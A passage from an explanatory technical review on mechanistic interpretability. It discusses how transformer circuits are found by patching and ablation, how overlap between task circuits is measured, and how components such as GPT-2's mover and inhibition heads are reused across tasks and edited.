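# Shared circuits in language models: how far tasks reuse the same components, and whether those components can be edited without collateral damage

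## Components, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. In language models, much of this work takes one task at a time and looks for a circuit, a small set of the model's parts that together cause its behaviour on that task. Engineers can use a circuit to decide which parts to change when they want to correct or remove a behaviour. However, circuits for different tasks often contain the same parts. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, on two tasks: working out who receives a gift, and naming the colour of an object on a table. In both tasks, largely the same attention heads copied the answer into the output. Whether an engineer can change a shared head for only one task depends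 on what the head does, how researchers establish that a task needs it, and what kind of change the engineer makes.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all circuit research concerns transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a vector to each position in the text. The vector starts as an embedding of the token at that position, and each layer of the model then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, its final value is a plain sum:

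final stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The model uses the stream at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. Its output at position i is

h(i) = Σ A(i, j) · W · x(j), summed over positions j,

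where x(j) is the stream at position j, W is a fixed matrix of learned weights, and A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i pays to position j. The model computes the shares afresh for every text, by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from each position j. So the question of where a head attends is separate from the question of what it copies once it attends there, and an experimenter can alter one without the other.

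A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. It maps the stream vector onto a larger set of hidden units, applies a non-linear function, and maps the result back into the stream. Each hidden unit is called an MLP neuron, and a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

"Component" here means an attention head or a whole MLP block. Both are much coarser units than neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models of two to four billion parameters. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Researchers also build circuits from features, which are learned directions in activation space.

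Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so it can influence every component in later layers, but it doesn't have to. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a head typically works with only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can use separate subspaces and not interact.

### Circuits, and one example of a circuit

This additive structure lets researchers draw a transformer as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can use its output. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such edges. A circuit is a sparse subgraph causally responsible for the model's behaviour on a task.

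The best-known example concerns indirect objects. Given "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to", a competent model continues with "Matthew". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to 26 of its 144 attention heads, and Merullo and colleagues later found the same types of head in GPT-2 Medium. The main line of the computation runs as follows:

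1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads, active at the second "Robert", detect that the name has already occurred.
2. Inhibition heads carry this signal to the last position, where it enters the queries of the mover heads and lowers their attention to "Robert".
3. Mover heads attend to the name that remains and copy it into the stream, which raises the logit of "Matthew".

Some attention heads make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found "negative" mover heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

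### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular head does this by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt ends "Matthew gave a ring to", so that the right answer becomes "Robert". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one head's output replaced by its value from the clean run. If this raises the probability of "Matthew" relative to "Robert", that head's output carries information about which name the sentence repeats.

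The usual measure of preference is the logit difference, the logit of "Matthew" minus the logit of "Robert". A component that makes names in general more likely raises both logits equally, so the difference doesn't change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most, but they warn that it can mislead. A patch that only damages the model lowers the logit of the wrong answer, which the corrupted run favoured, and so looks like a recovery.

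They also stress that patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both sentences in the example contain two names and repeat one of them, so a head that detects that a name repeats, but not which one, would give the same output for both, and patching would miss it. Wang and colleagues therefore took their replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated.

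The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether they suffice to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the behaviour needs the clean ones. Suppose that two heads feed a third component, which works only if both inputs are right. Restoring just one head doesn't restore the behaviour, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either input is enough, restoring one head restores the behaviour, and corrupting just one does no harm. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit.

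Plain activation patching leaves another ambiguity. Patching an inhibition head shifts the logit difference, but the head might act on the logits directly or only by way of the movers. Path patching separates these routes by picking a sender and a receiver. The version that Merullo and colleagues describe takes four passes through the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
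3. Run the corrupted prompt with the sender's clean output. Hold the later heads at their corrupted values, except for the receiver, which computes its output anew from the changed stream. Save that output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt once more with only the receiver's new output inserted, and measure the change in the logits.

When Wang and colleagues applied path patching to GPT-2 Small, they let the MLP blocks recompute, so the "direct" path between two heads may still pass through an MLP. They worked backwards from the output, first looking for heads with a direct effect on the logits, and found three movers. They then looked for heads that affect the logits through the movers' queries and found four inhibition heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour arises.

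### Ablation, and the tests a circuit has to pass

Patching one activation at a time is good for exploration. To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate many components together, replacing their outputs with one of several kinds of uninformative values.

Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This is simple but somewhat arbitrary, since later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation substitutes the average output over a reference set of texts. If the reference sentences share the example's grammar but use other names, the average of a mover's output keeps the information that the word is a name but loses which name it is. Resample ablation inserts the value from a different input, the same operation as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it because it gives precise control over what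 changes and tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

The choice between zero and mean ablation does not always matter much. Li and Subramani used zero ablation and repeated their main experiments with mean ablation. For circuits made of components, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method of selecting the circuit.

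With ablation in hand, two tests are standard. A circuit is sufficient, or "faithful", if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put this on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score on the task, b is the full model's score on clean prompts, and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio and reported that their circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

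A circuit is necessary if performance falls when the circuit itself is ablated. Some loss is to be expected from removing any sizeable piece of a network, so Li and Subramani compare it with a control, a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

Passing one test does not imply passing the other. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main movers in GPT-2 Small at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup movers, had taken over the copying. The main movers are part of how the intact model does the task, but a test of necessity on those heads alone would have suggested otherwise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally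 that a successful patch shows one way to control a behaviour, but not whether other pathways would work equally well.

A more serious gap for editing is that both tests look at only one task. A component that every task needs will pass the necessity test for each of them, but an engineer can't tell from the result for one task that removing the component harms the rest. Li and Subramani therefore argue that circuits should also be tested for specificity, by comparing the damage across tasks.

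### Scoring every component at once

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, which is slow for a large model and hopeless for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate from calculus. Let a(x) be a component's activation on the clean prompt, a(x′) its activation on the corrupted prompt, and L the log-probability of the correct answer. The estimated effect of patching is the change in the activation multiplied by the sensitivity of L to that activation:

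score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L(x)/∂a

When the activation is a vector, the product is a dot product. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so scoring every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The estimate fails where the gradient is flat. Take an invented unit whose activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and suppose that L rises one for one with the activation up to 1 and then levels off. Patching the unit would lower L by 1. But at the clean value of 2 the slope is zero, and the score is zero as well. Hanna and colleagues borrowed a remedy from earlier work on attributing predictions to input words. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over m points on a straight line between the two prompts:

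score = (a(x′) − a(x)) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a, for k = 0, 1, …, m − 1

Here z and z′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and the model runs on blends of the two. In the toy case, if the activation changes linearly with the blend, the slopes at five points are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, which gives a score of −1.2, close to the true value of −1.

Hanna and colleagues recommend m = 5, which limits the computation needed. They scored edges, while the formula above is the version Li and Subramani use for components and neurons. In either version, the researcher ranks the units by score and builds the circuit from the high-ranking ones. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from the single gradient, although circuits from real patching were sometimes better than both. *Addressing the Reasoning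 Gap* (2026), a paper on knowledge editing, uses EAP-IG to locate the subgraph responsible for a behaviour. Because the method is an approximation, a high score is a reason to test a component but does not prove its role.

### Three ways to change a shared component

Ablation is both a test and the bluntest kind of edit. If an engineer leaves a head ablated, the model loses any information from that head that varied with the input, for every task that used it.

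Rewriting weights is also permanent, but can be more selective. If an edit adds a matrix Δ to a weight matrix W, the output for an input vector v changes from Wv to Wv + Δv. Another task is unaffected to the extent that Δv stays near zero for that task's input vectors to W. Whether an editor can find such a Δ depends on how different the two tasks' vectors are, which a circuit diagram with one node per component does not show. Li and Subramani accordingly caution that modifying particular matrices may disturb other behaviours that rely on them.

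The remaining option is to leave the weights alone and change activations only on chosen inputs while the model runs. Merullo and colleagues did this in the colour task, where GPT-2 Medium has to name the colour of one of three objects. The model normally succeeds 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads that help with indirect objects were active here too, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Since the weights had not changed, the same four heads would process the sentence about Matthew and Robert exactly as before.

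So a shared head can be changed for one task alone, at least in an experiment where the experimenters already know which colours are wrong in every prompt. A practical version of this intervention would have to recognise the task and identify the wrong options by itself, and any collateral damage would depend largely on how often it intervened where it should not.

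## How the overlap between two circuits is measured

An edit to one task's circuit is more likely to disturb another task if the two circuits share many components. Researchers measure this overlap in several ways, which can give very different results for the same pair of circuits. Some of the overlap may also come from how researchers build circuits rather than from anything the tasks share.

### Counting shared units

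The usual measure is Jaccard overlap. For circuits A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

that is, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no unit in common. Some papers instead report the share of one circuit found in another, |A ∩ B| / |A|.

Suppose two circuits of 28 and 29 attention heads have 22 heads in common. Then 79% of the smaller circuit's heads are also in the larger one, and 76% of the larger circuit's heads are also in the smaller. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared heads by the number of different heads in the pair, 28 + 29 − 22 = 35, which gives 22/35, or 0.63. For two circuits of equal size, a share s corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of s/(2 − s), so a share of one half corresponds to an overlap of one third. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues' result for the gift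 and colour tasks as 78% of heads in common, which is a share and so is not directly comparable with Jaccard figures from other papers.

The gap between overlap measures widens when the circuits differ in size. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani's neuron-level circuit for a multiple-choice question about colours has about 6,900 MLP neurons. The circuits for their five other tasks have about 1,200 on average, of which about 200 are also in the colour circuit. From these averages, the Jaccard overlap is about 0.03. The shared neurons make up about 3% of the colour circuit but 16% of the other task's circuit. For an engineer who plans to change every neuron in the colour circuit, the 16% is the relevant figure, because the edit would touch that much of the other circuit.

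### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two circuits drawn at random will also share a few units. If a model has N units and the circuits have n and K of them, they share nK/N units on average. GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads, so random sets of 28 and 29 heads share about 2 on average (28 × 29 / 384), which is a Jaccard overlap of about 0.04.

Hanna and colleagues turn this into a significance test. The probability that random circuits share exactly k units is

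P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up P(k) for the observed overlap and everything above it gives the probability of doing at least as well by luck. This is a low bar. In the GPT-2 Medium example, seven shared heads would already be significant at the 1% level, although the Jaccard overlap would be only 0.14.

The test also assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter a circuit, which is badly wrong when attention heads and MLP blocks count as the same kind of node. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani keep the top 10% of components for each prompt, the circuit has 24 components, and with EAP-IG between 20 and 24 of these are MLP blocks, on average, depending on the task. Take two such circuits with 22 MLP blocks each. Since there are only 26 blocks to choose from, the circuits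 must share at least 22 + 22 − 26 = 18 of them. Their Jaccard overlap is therefore at least 18 / (24 + 24 − 18) = 0.6, whatever the two tasks are. (This minimum is arithmetic from the circuit sizes in Li and Subramani's paper, not a result that they report.)

A fairer baseline randomly draws the same number of components of each type. For these two circuits, it gives an expected overlap of about 0.63, compared with about 0.05 when the draw ignores type. Li and Subramani found overlaps between 0.62 and 1.00 in two Gemma-2 models, and the circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions and for finding indirect objects were identical. The lowest overlap is about what the fairer baseline predicts for unrelated tasks.

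This forced overlap is smaller in a model with more heads per layer. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% is 70 components. The addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks and the colour circuit contains about 20 of them, so the minimum overlap is only 0.17. Neuron circuits have no such minimum, because each contains at most a few per cent of several hundred thousand neurons. Part of any difference between component overlap and neuron overlap therefore comes from their different baselines.

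### Edges, and running one circuit on another task

Counting shared nodes ignores how they connect. Suppose one circuit sends head A's output to head C and head B's output to head D, while another sends A's output to D and B's to C. Their node overlap is 1 and their edge overlap is 0.

Hanna and colleagues measured node overlap and edge overlap between circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they had found that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. Every pair of circuits had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, but edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15. These edge overlaps are still well above chance, since two random sets of 300 edges out of 32,491 would share only about three.

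Overlap was highest between tasks that are variants of each other. The circuits for three tasks that asked for a number larger than a number in the prompt, such as the end year of a war that began in 1741, overlapped by at least 0.6 in nodes and about 0.4 in edges. The circuits for naming a capital's country and naming a country's capital also overlapped heavily in both nodes and edges. Hypernymy, the task of naming the category a word belongs to ("gems" for diamonds), had high node overlap with the two capital tasks, but its edge overlap with them was not unusual. The model seems to use many of the same components for hypernymy and the capital tasks but connect them differently.

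Hanna and colleagues measured cross-task faithfulness to find out whether overlap reflects shared function. They kept one task's circuit, ablated everything else, and tested the ablated model on a different task. They scaled the score so that 1 means the first task's circuit does as well on the second task as that task's own circuit. If the model solves two tasks with the same mechanism, each circuit should work for the other task.

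Intermediate levels of node overlap were a poor guide to whether one task's circuit would work on another task. The hypernymy circuit and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on hypernymy. Two of the larger-number tasks had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other task. Across all pairs, node overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but Hanna and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because it is obvious that circuits with almost nothing in common will fail on each other's tasks and that identical circuits will succeed.

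Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict 0.61 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. Hanna and colleagues therefore tried measuring the share of one circuit that also appears in the other. This measure captured how the hypernymy circuit, which is much larger than the rest, contains a good part of several others. But it also overstated the similarity of some pairs, including hypernymy and the larger-number tasks.

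All these measures give every unit the same weight, even though some matter more than others. The edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, for example, is often crucial, and a circuit without it may fail completely. Hanna and colleagues examined a circuit that single-gradient attribution had found for identifying indirect objects. It contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built circuit, but its faithfulness was 0%. They suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

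Cross-task faithfulness favors larger circuits. The whole model, taken as a circuit, is perfectly faithful to every task. If a large circuit does well on a second task, it contains enough components to perform that task, but the two tasks may use different parts of the circuit.

### Attribution method, cutoff and ablation

A circuit also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani extracted their circuits with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it changes how the gradient passes back through the model. It treats the attention shares and the rescaling factors as constants, and it halves the gradient where an MLP block multiplies two signals. At each non-linear function, it replaces the local slope with the ratio of output to input. In the earlier example of an effect that levels off at 1, the slope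 at an activation of 2 is zero but the ratio is 0.5, so the activation still receives some credit. RelP needs one backward pass, while EAP-IG needs five with the recommended setting.

Changing the method used to find a circuit altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a mean overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

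Some of this difference comes from the mix of components in the circuits. MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. RelP circuits in Gemma-2-2B contain far more attention heads, between 39% and 81% depending on the task, which limits their overlap with the EAP-IG circuits. But the two methods' circuits also differ in the Llama models, where they overlapped by 0.15 to 0.45 for the same task. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG scores estimate the effect of putting corrupted activations into the clean run, while their RelP scores estimate the effect of putting clean activations into the corrupted run. Patching in these two directions can pick out different components, which may explain part of the difference.

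Researchers have no agreed correct circuit to check either method against. Comparing tasks is meaningful only if the same method produced both circuits, and even then a figure like 0.56 depends on the method as well as the model.

Measured overlap also depends on the cutoffs used to build the circuits. Li and Subramani took the top-scoring components for every prompt, then kept those that appeared in at least a given fraction of the prompts. With RelP, mean component overlap between tasks was about 0.38 when a component had to appear in half of the prompts, and nearly zero when it had to appear in all of them. With EAP-IG, overlap was much less sensitive to the cutoff, staying between 0.36 and 0.80 in every model as long as the circuits were built from at least the top 5% of components.

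Researchers choose a type of ablation at two points. One is when they test a finished circuit, using zero, mean or resample ablation. This choice affects faithfulness and necessity but not overlap, because the circuits have already been found. In the two Llama models, switching from zero to mean ablation lowered the average necessity of the RelP neuron circuits from 0.48 to 0.39 in one model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

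Earlier in the process, the researcher also chooses the corrupted prompts, which determine the scores. In the indirect-object task, Hanna and colleagues replace the repeated name with a third name, so that no name repeats. Li and Subramani swap the two names, so one name still repeats. As in the example of Matthew and Robert, a swap misses the heads that detect only that a name repeats. These two choices could therefore lead to different circuits for what looks like the same task, even in the same model.

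### Circuits for different prompts of one task

A task's circuit summarizes many prompts, and the circuits for individual prompts may differ. In Li and Subramani's data, components recur quite reliably. For the median combination of model and task, 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's EAP-IG circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts. With RelP the figure was 78.4%. For neurons, the figures were only 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively. Some of the recurrence among components is unavoidable, at least in the Gemma models, because every circuit has to draw on the same 26 MLP blocks.

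Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a component's importance as a random variable and report its spread. The exact effect of patching a component is well defined for one pair of clean and corrupted prompts, but a circuit for the whole task is based on the average effect over a sample of pairs. Opposite effects cancel in this average, so a component that raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half gets a score of zero, the same as a component that does nothing.

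Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects for every edge of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task and found that the effects varied widely between prompts from the same distribution. Gradient approximations added further noise. They then resampled the data 100 times with replacement, repeated the circuit search on each sample, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the resulting edge sets. They also paraphrased prompts and varied the corruption, the averaging rule and the attribution method. Nearly every kind of small change produced very different circuits, so the overlap between two tasks means little unless it is compared with the overlap between circuits found for one task from different samples of its prompts.

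Some of the variation is systematic. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. He avoided a cutoff on edges by keeping a score for each of the model's roughly 79,000 edges and comparing groups by the rank correlation of their scores. To count distinct circuits, however, he still needed a cutoff for how correlated two groups must be to share one. With a cutoff of 0.4, addition has one circuit. At 0.6 it has about five, with separate ones for problems where the first number is longer and where the second is longer. Near 1, each group has its own. The split between longer-first and longer-second problems matches a difference in the model's behaviour, since swapping the two operands sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%.

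However, two circuits can differ in structure and still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model only has to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They drew the tokens from four bands of training-data frequency, added a control condition, and extracted 75 circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To find each circuit, they removed edges one at a time if patching them had little effect.

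The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but edges found for one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a model contains many interchangeable subgraphs for a task and that a search returns one of them more or less by chance. They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two separate rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two.

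They also found that a common shortcut hides the problem. Many studies test a circuit by keeping all outgoing edges of every selected component, not just the edges the search selected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In a cross-task test, the same shortcut could make one task's circuit appear to work for another because of edges that belong to neither circuit.

The degree of overlap between two circuits does not prove whether they compute the same thing. The circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues consist of edges between whole components, so their tests would not detect an edge that carries different information for different prompts.

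Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, split edges into smaller pieces. For each head that attends from one token to another, their method splits the outputs of earlier components into the directions that the head uses to compute attention. It removes the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold, then traces those pieces back through the model in the same way. The method needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt, so it yields a circuit for each prompt.

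On the indirect-object task, these circuits fell into clear clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on the wording in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The same heads received different signals in different clusters. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in four languages, the circuits shared many components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Two tasks can therefore have high node overlap whether their shared components receive the same signals or different ones. An editing method that works on signals could distinguish these cases, but one that removes whole components could not.

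## Reuse of components in related tasks

If a language model handled every task in its own way, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. This concern led Merullo and colleagues to compare the indirect-object and colour tasks, which differ in wording and subject matter but might call for the same procedure. Later studies made similar comparisons for number sequences, edits to strings of symbols, English and Chinese, and grammar and arithmetic.

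### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

Each prompt in the colour task contains a worked example, followed by a question about the colour of one of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours and is right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It does much better on the name task, where it assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in all 1,000 test sentences. Both tasks require the model to match a word with an earlier mention and then copy a token into the output.

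Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits backwards from the output with path patching. The last step is nearly the same in both. Mover heads 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 (15.14 is head 14 in layer 15) copy names in one task and colours in the other, but their relative importance differs. Head 15.14 alone contributes 28% of the logit difference in the colour task, while 18.5 matters much more for names. In the first step, duplicate-token and induction heads such as 6.4 and 9.3 detect that the pencil in the question has occurred before, and largely the same heads detect the second "Robert" in the sentence about Matthew and Robert.

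The circuits differ in how they use this detection. In the names task, it reaches the movers through the three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13). In the colours task, three "content gatherer" heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend from the last position to the object in the question and signal to the movers which object's colour to copy. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

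In the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their signal over all the colours and slightly hinder the model. Replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover, head 19.1, is the most important head in the name task, where it attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. In the colour task it mostly attends to the first token of the prompt, a common sign that a head is inactive, and contributes only about 1% of the logit difference.

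Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching and found that 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, belong to both circuits. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover appear only in the indirect-object circuit, and the three content gatherers appear only in the colour circuit. Since 25 + 4 + 3 = 32, the 32 must be all the heads found in either circuit, which makes the 78% a Jaccard overlap. The shared heads make up 86% of the indirect-object circuit (25 of 29) and 89% of the colour circuit (25 of 28).

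To check that this overlap was unusual, they traced two more circuits in the same model, one for completing the end year of a war (the Greater Than task) and one for naming a country's capital. Three of the Greater Than circuit's 18 components (16.7%) are also in the indirect-object circuit, and four (22.2%) are in the colour circuit. Four of the capital circuit's 16 components (25%) are in both.

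These percentages are not directly comparable with the 78%, because nine of the components in each of the two comparison circuits are MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues did not count in the name and colour circuits. Among attention heads alone, the shares rise to three of nine, four of nine and four of seven. But these circuits are small, and the Jaccard overlaps between the sets of heads are about 0.1, based on the heads that the paper lists. The name and colour circuits are therefore much more alike than either is to the comparison circuits, even when all are measured the same way.

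The heads that recur in the comparison tasks perform general steps. The Greater Than circuit shares three induction heads with both main circuits. The four shared heads in the capital circuit, including head 19.15, are movers. They copy the capital's name out of the vector at the country's position, where earlier MLP blocks have built it up. Ablating a mover to change how the model handles names could therefore also affect its recall of facts.

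Merullo and colleagues then looked at two larger versions of GPT-2, but only at the heads that act directly on the logits. Five of the ten most important heads were the same for both tasks in GPT-2 Large, but none were in GPT-2 XL. Four of the top ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL still behaved as movers on colour prompts, and a fifth behaved as a negative mover. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more paths through the network, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads. This may reduce the collateral damage from editing a head, but a head outside the top ten for a task can still contribute to it, so editing that head could still do some damage.

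### Repairing the colour task

Merullo and colleagues used the inhibition heads to test whether the shared heads work together in the same way in both tasks. If inhibition heads and movers form a unit that works regardless of subject matter, a better inhibition signal should make the movers choose the right colour. The intervention described earlier tested this prediction by making the three inhibition heads and the negative mover attend to the wrong colours.

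Changing all four heads raised accuracy to 93.7%, compared with 78.1% for changing the negative mover alone and 81.5% for changing the inhibition heads alone. The gain from the negative mover is not very surprising, since it lowers the logit of whatever it attends to and the experimenters made it attend to the wrong answers. The inhibition heads are better evidence of a shared mechanism, because they act mainly through other heads. One of them, 12.3, also affects the logits directly, but not enough to explain the gain.

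The mover heads changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit. On the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, their attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose. Their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. Across all heads, those that had affected the logits most before the intervention tended to gain the most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

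Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model does not do this by itself because the inhibition heads may have to act before the model has fully identified the object in the question. The content gatherers, which identify that object, are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

The repair did not change the weights, so it does not show that a permanent edit would leave other tasks unharmed. A permanent edit would have to change the weights that determine where these heads attend, and those weights also determine their attention to the repeated name in the indirect-object task.

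### Running one task's circuit on another

Names and colours share only a procedure, whereas sequences such as "1, 2, 3" and "January, February, March" are more closely related because both follow the order of the natural numbers. *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model* (Lan and Barez, 2023; later version with Philip Torr, 2024) compared numerals, number words and months in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt contains a short sequence within other text, such as a list of people born in successive months, and the model has to supply the next member.

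To find each circuit, Lan and Barez started with the whole model and tried removing one component at a time, going back and forth through the layers. They replaced each component with its average activation on scrambled sequences, and left it out if the remaining components still achieved at least 80% of the full model's logit difference. This difference is the logit of the correct next member minus the logit of the last member shown, so it falls as the model becomes more likely to repeat "3" than to continue with "4".

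Heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 appear in all three circuits. They belong to a shared part that detects the members of a sequence and predicts the next one. The number-word circuit contains all of the numeral circuit except head 5.0. Lan and Barez then ran each circuit alone on all three tasks, with the indirect-object circuit as a control. The table shows the resulting logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

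| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

Each circuit scores about 80% on its own task because pruning stopped at that level. The number-word circuit also works for numerals, but the numeral circuit reaches less than half of the full model's performance on number words, which seem to need additional components. On months, the numeral and number-word circuits do better than the full model. Lan and Barez attribute this to components that suppress the correct answer, such as inhibition heads, which the smaller circuits leave out. With only the indirect-object circuit, the model tends to repeat the last member of the sequence on all three tasks.

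The table shows what a circuit can do without the rest of the model, but an engineer usually wants to change a few components and keep the rest. In the same paper, Lan and Barez report a test closer to that situation. They call a head important if removing it from a circuit lowers performance by at least 20% on average, and the three shared heads met this standard. However, they removed heads from circuits they had already pruned, which may have had no backup heads to take over, so the damage in the full model could be smaller.

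With ordinary language tasks, researchers have to guess which steps two tasks have in common. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, avoided this by using ten simple operations on strings of symbols. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" adds the last symbol again, and "repeat" writes the whole string twice. "Swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, "shift" moves the first symbol to the end, and "reverse" writes the string backwards. The other four operations join two strings or delete one of them. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on all ten, and its accuracy was between 83% and 100%, depending on the operation.

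They built circuits from units much smaller than components. Each unit is one coordinate of the vector that an attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream. They gave every unit i an adjustable number s(i) and trained these numbers to minimize

loss = difference from the full model's output + λ · Σ σ(β · s(i)).

The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the unit's real activation to keep. β grows during training and pushes these values towards 0 or 1, so the final circuit either keeps a unit's activation or replaces it with the unit's average. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Mondorf and colleagues tested the method on small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered the correct units. Five training runs with different random seeds gave identical circuits for the operation "prepend", which joins two strings in reverse order.

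The circuits contain between 13% and 39% of the units. Most pairs of circuits have a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30, but the circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlap with each other by 0.36 to 0.42. Each of these three contains about 16% of the units, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.09. Similar operations therefore share more units than expected by chance, though some of the excess could be because certain types of block contribute more units to every circuit.

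However, the amount of overlap did not predict whether one circuit could perform another circuit's task. The clearest example is copying, which has the smallest of the ten circuits.

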